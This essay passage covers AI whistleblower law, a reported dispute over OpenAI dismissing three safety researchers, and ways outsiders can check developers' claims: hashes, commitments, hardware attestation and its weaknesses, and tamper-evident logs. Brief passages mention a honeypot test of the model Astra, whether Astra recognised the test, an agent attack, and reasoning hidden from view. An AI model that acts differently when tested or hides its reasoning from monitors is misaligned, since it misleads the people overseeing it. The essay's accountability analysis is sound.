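Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. They can go public if the authority they report to fails to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 doesn't mention journalists or outside safety groups. But a researcher in San Francisco would probably find it hard to use the directive, because it works through the employment laws of European countries.

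These laws also protect reports without ensuring that they are accurate. An engineer who sees one team's work may misunderstand another's, and a dismissed employee may want revenge. Officials still have to find the records that would confirm a report, and an employee helps them most when she can tell them which records exist.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the contact for METR and Redwood Research, so the dispute that followed is partly about what an employee may tell an outside assessor.

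The Wall Street Journal gives the background in an account that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal in August, which Balesni says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

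On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, the company dismissed all three.

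The two sides explain the dismissals very differently:

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They had raised safety concerns or worked with outside safety groups | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once |
| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their work, and they coordinated it with directors and executives | The mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group |
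| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access was left over from recruiting work. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not a problem |
| Leaks | They never shared confidential information outside the company | There was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter describes |

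Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her access to the executive's inbox. According to Financial Express, she had asked the IT department to remove that access, but they hadn't. All three say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled.

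OpenAI's research leaders replied that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that fierce arguments about safety happen there every day. They agreed with the researchers that the industry needs to keep models' reasoning visible. They also said OpenAI was still arranging for outside assessors to work inside the company, which it did announce in November. They gave no details of the alleged breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

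Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute. The public doesn't know which information the researchers allegedly mishandled, whether OpenAI had authorised the particular messages, or who spoke to The Information. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to reporters. OpenAI told Wang that her access to the inbox was the reason, but later said the access itself wasn't a problem. It may have objected to something she did with the access, but it hasn't said so.

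Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about approved apps, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because it was tired of their arguments. OpenAI had a legitimate secret to protect, since a rival could learn a lot from a description of a new model design. Even Anthropic's much more generous agreement with METR excludes model architecture. But a company that wanted to punish critics would also cite confidentiality. Disappearing messages also make it harder for either side to prove what anyone sent.

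SB 53 might help the researchers only in part. It could protect a report one of them had made to a manager about a specific danger of catastrophe, but not a conversation with METR or Redwood, because the law doesn't list outside assessors among the people an employee can safely tell. This gap is serious now that developers rely on assessors who need to talk to staff. Korbak says former colleagues are afraid to speak to third parties, and he wants companies to write clear rules for these conversations. He has an interest in saying this, but the fear would be reasonable whichever account is right, since the remaining staff don't know exactly which conduct led to the dismissals.

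The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information, and to answer their questions by 13 November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees tentative signs that a federal law protecting whistleblowers on AI staff could win enough votes to survive a presidential veto.

### Proof by fingerprint

Suppose a developer gives AISI a cautious model to test and then sells customers a different one. Neither AISI nor a customer could easily tell from the model's answers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) looked for ways outsiders could check claims like "this is the model we tested" without taking the company's word. Besides audits, it proposed chips that can certify what they are running, and software that keeps tamper-evident records.

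Both rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A model is a file containing billions of numbers, called weights. To see how a fingerprint works, take a toy model with only four weights, 3, 8, 2 and 5. Start with 7. For each weight, multiply the running total by 10, add the weight, divide by 97 and keep only the remainder:

- 7 × 10 + 3 = 73, remainder 73
- 73 × 10 + 8 = 738, remainder 59
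- 59 × 10 + 2 = 592, remainder 10
- 10 × 10 + 5 = 105, remainder 8

The fingerprint is 8. If the company changes the second weight from 8 to 9, the remainders become 73, 60, 20 and 11, so the fingerprint is 11 and the change is obvious. A reader who knows only that the fingerprint is 8 can't work out the weights, because a huge number of models would have the same fingerprint.

That last property also makes the toy version easy to cheat. A company could replace the final 5 with 102 and still get 8. Real hash functions have so many possible fingerprints that finding such a replacement isn't practical. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10^77, and nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

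Cryptographers call it a commitment when a company publishes a fingerprint before anyone needs to check it. A company can commit to documents as well as models. For example, a developer could publish the fingerprint of a list of forty planned safety tests before running them. If it later reported ten good results, a regulator could ask for the list, check it against the fingerprint and demand the other thirty results. If the document is short, the company should add a secret random number before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, if the document stated only a test result, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 501 possibilities, from "0 failures in 500 runs" to "500 failures in 500 runs", and see which one matched.

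A commitment doesn't establish which model a customer is using, because the company could change the model and keep sending out the old fingerprint. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of which software and weights the machine has loaded. The customer checks the signature with a public key from the manufacturer, then compares the fingerprint in the statement with the one from AISI's test, all without seeing the weights. Nvidia has added this kind of feature to the chips that many developers use.

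She now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and no one has made the chips tamper-proof. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract the keys meant to guarantee the chip's attestations. Developers and their cloud suppliers have that access to their own servers. Attestation still makes cheating harder, because the attack takes skill and several people would have to keep it secret, but it protects better against careless substitution than against determined fraud.

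The fingerprint also has to cover everything else that affects the model's behaviour, including its standing instructions, its safeguards and the tools it can use. Companies change these often, and two products with identical weights can behave very differently. A developer that attested only the weights could remove the filter for dangerous biology questions and still truthfully say that it was selling the model AISI had tested.

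The same method can protect a transcript. If each entry's fingerprint includes the fingerprint of the entry before, as in the running total above, nobody can delete an entry from the middle without changing every fingerprint after it. If the log had been chained this way and a fingerprint published on the day, METR and Redwood could have detected any entry missing from the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. But the method can't reveal an agent that ran on a machine with no log.

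"Zero-knowledge" proofs can show that a model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular score, without revealing the model or requiring trust in a chip. For now, producing these proofs takes far more computing power than running the model, so nobody can use them for a full set of tests on a frontier system.

None of these methods can establish how strong the evidence is. OpenAI could prove that the transcripts of the honeypot test were complete, that they came from Astra and that Astra never attacked the planted services. A reader would still have to decide whether two services were enough, and whether Astra had recognised the test.
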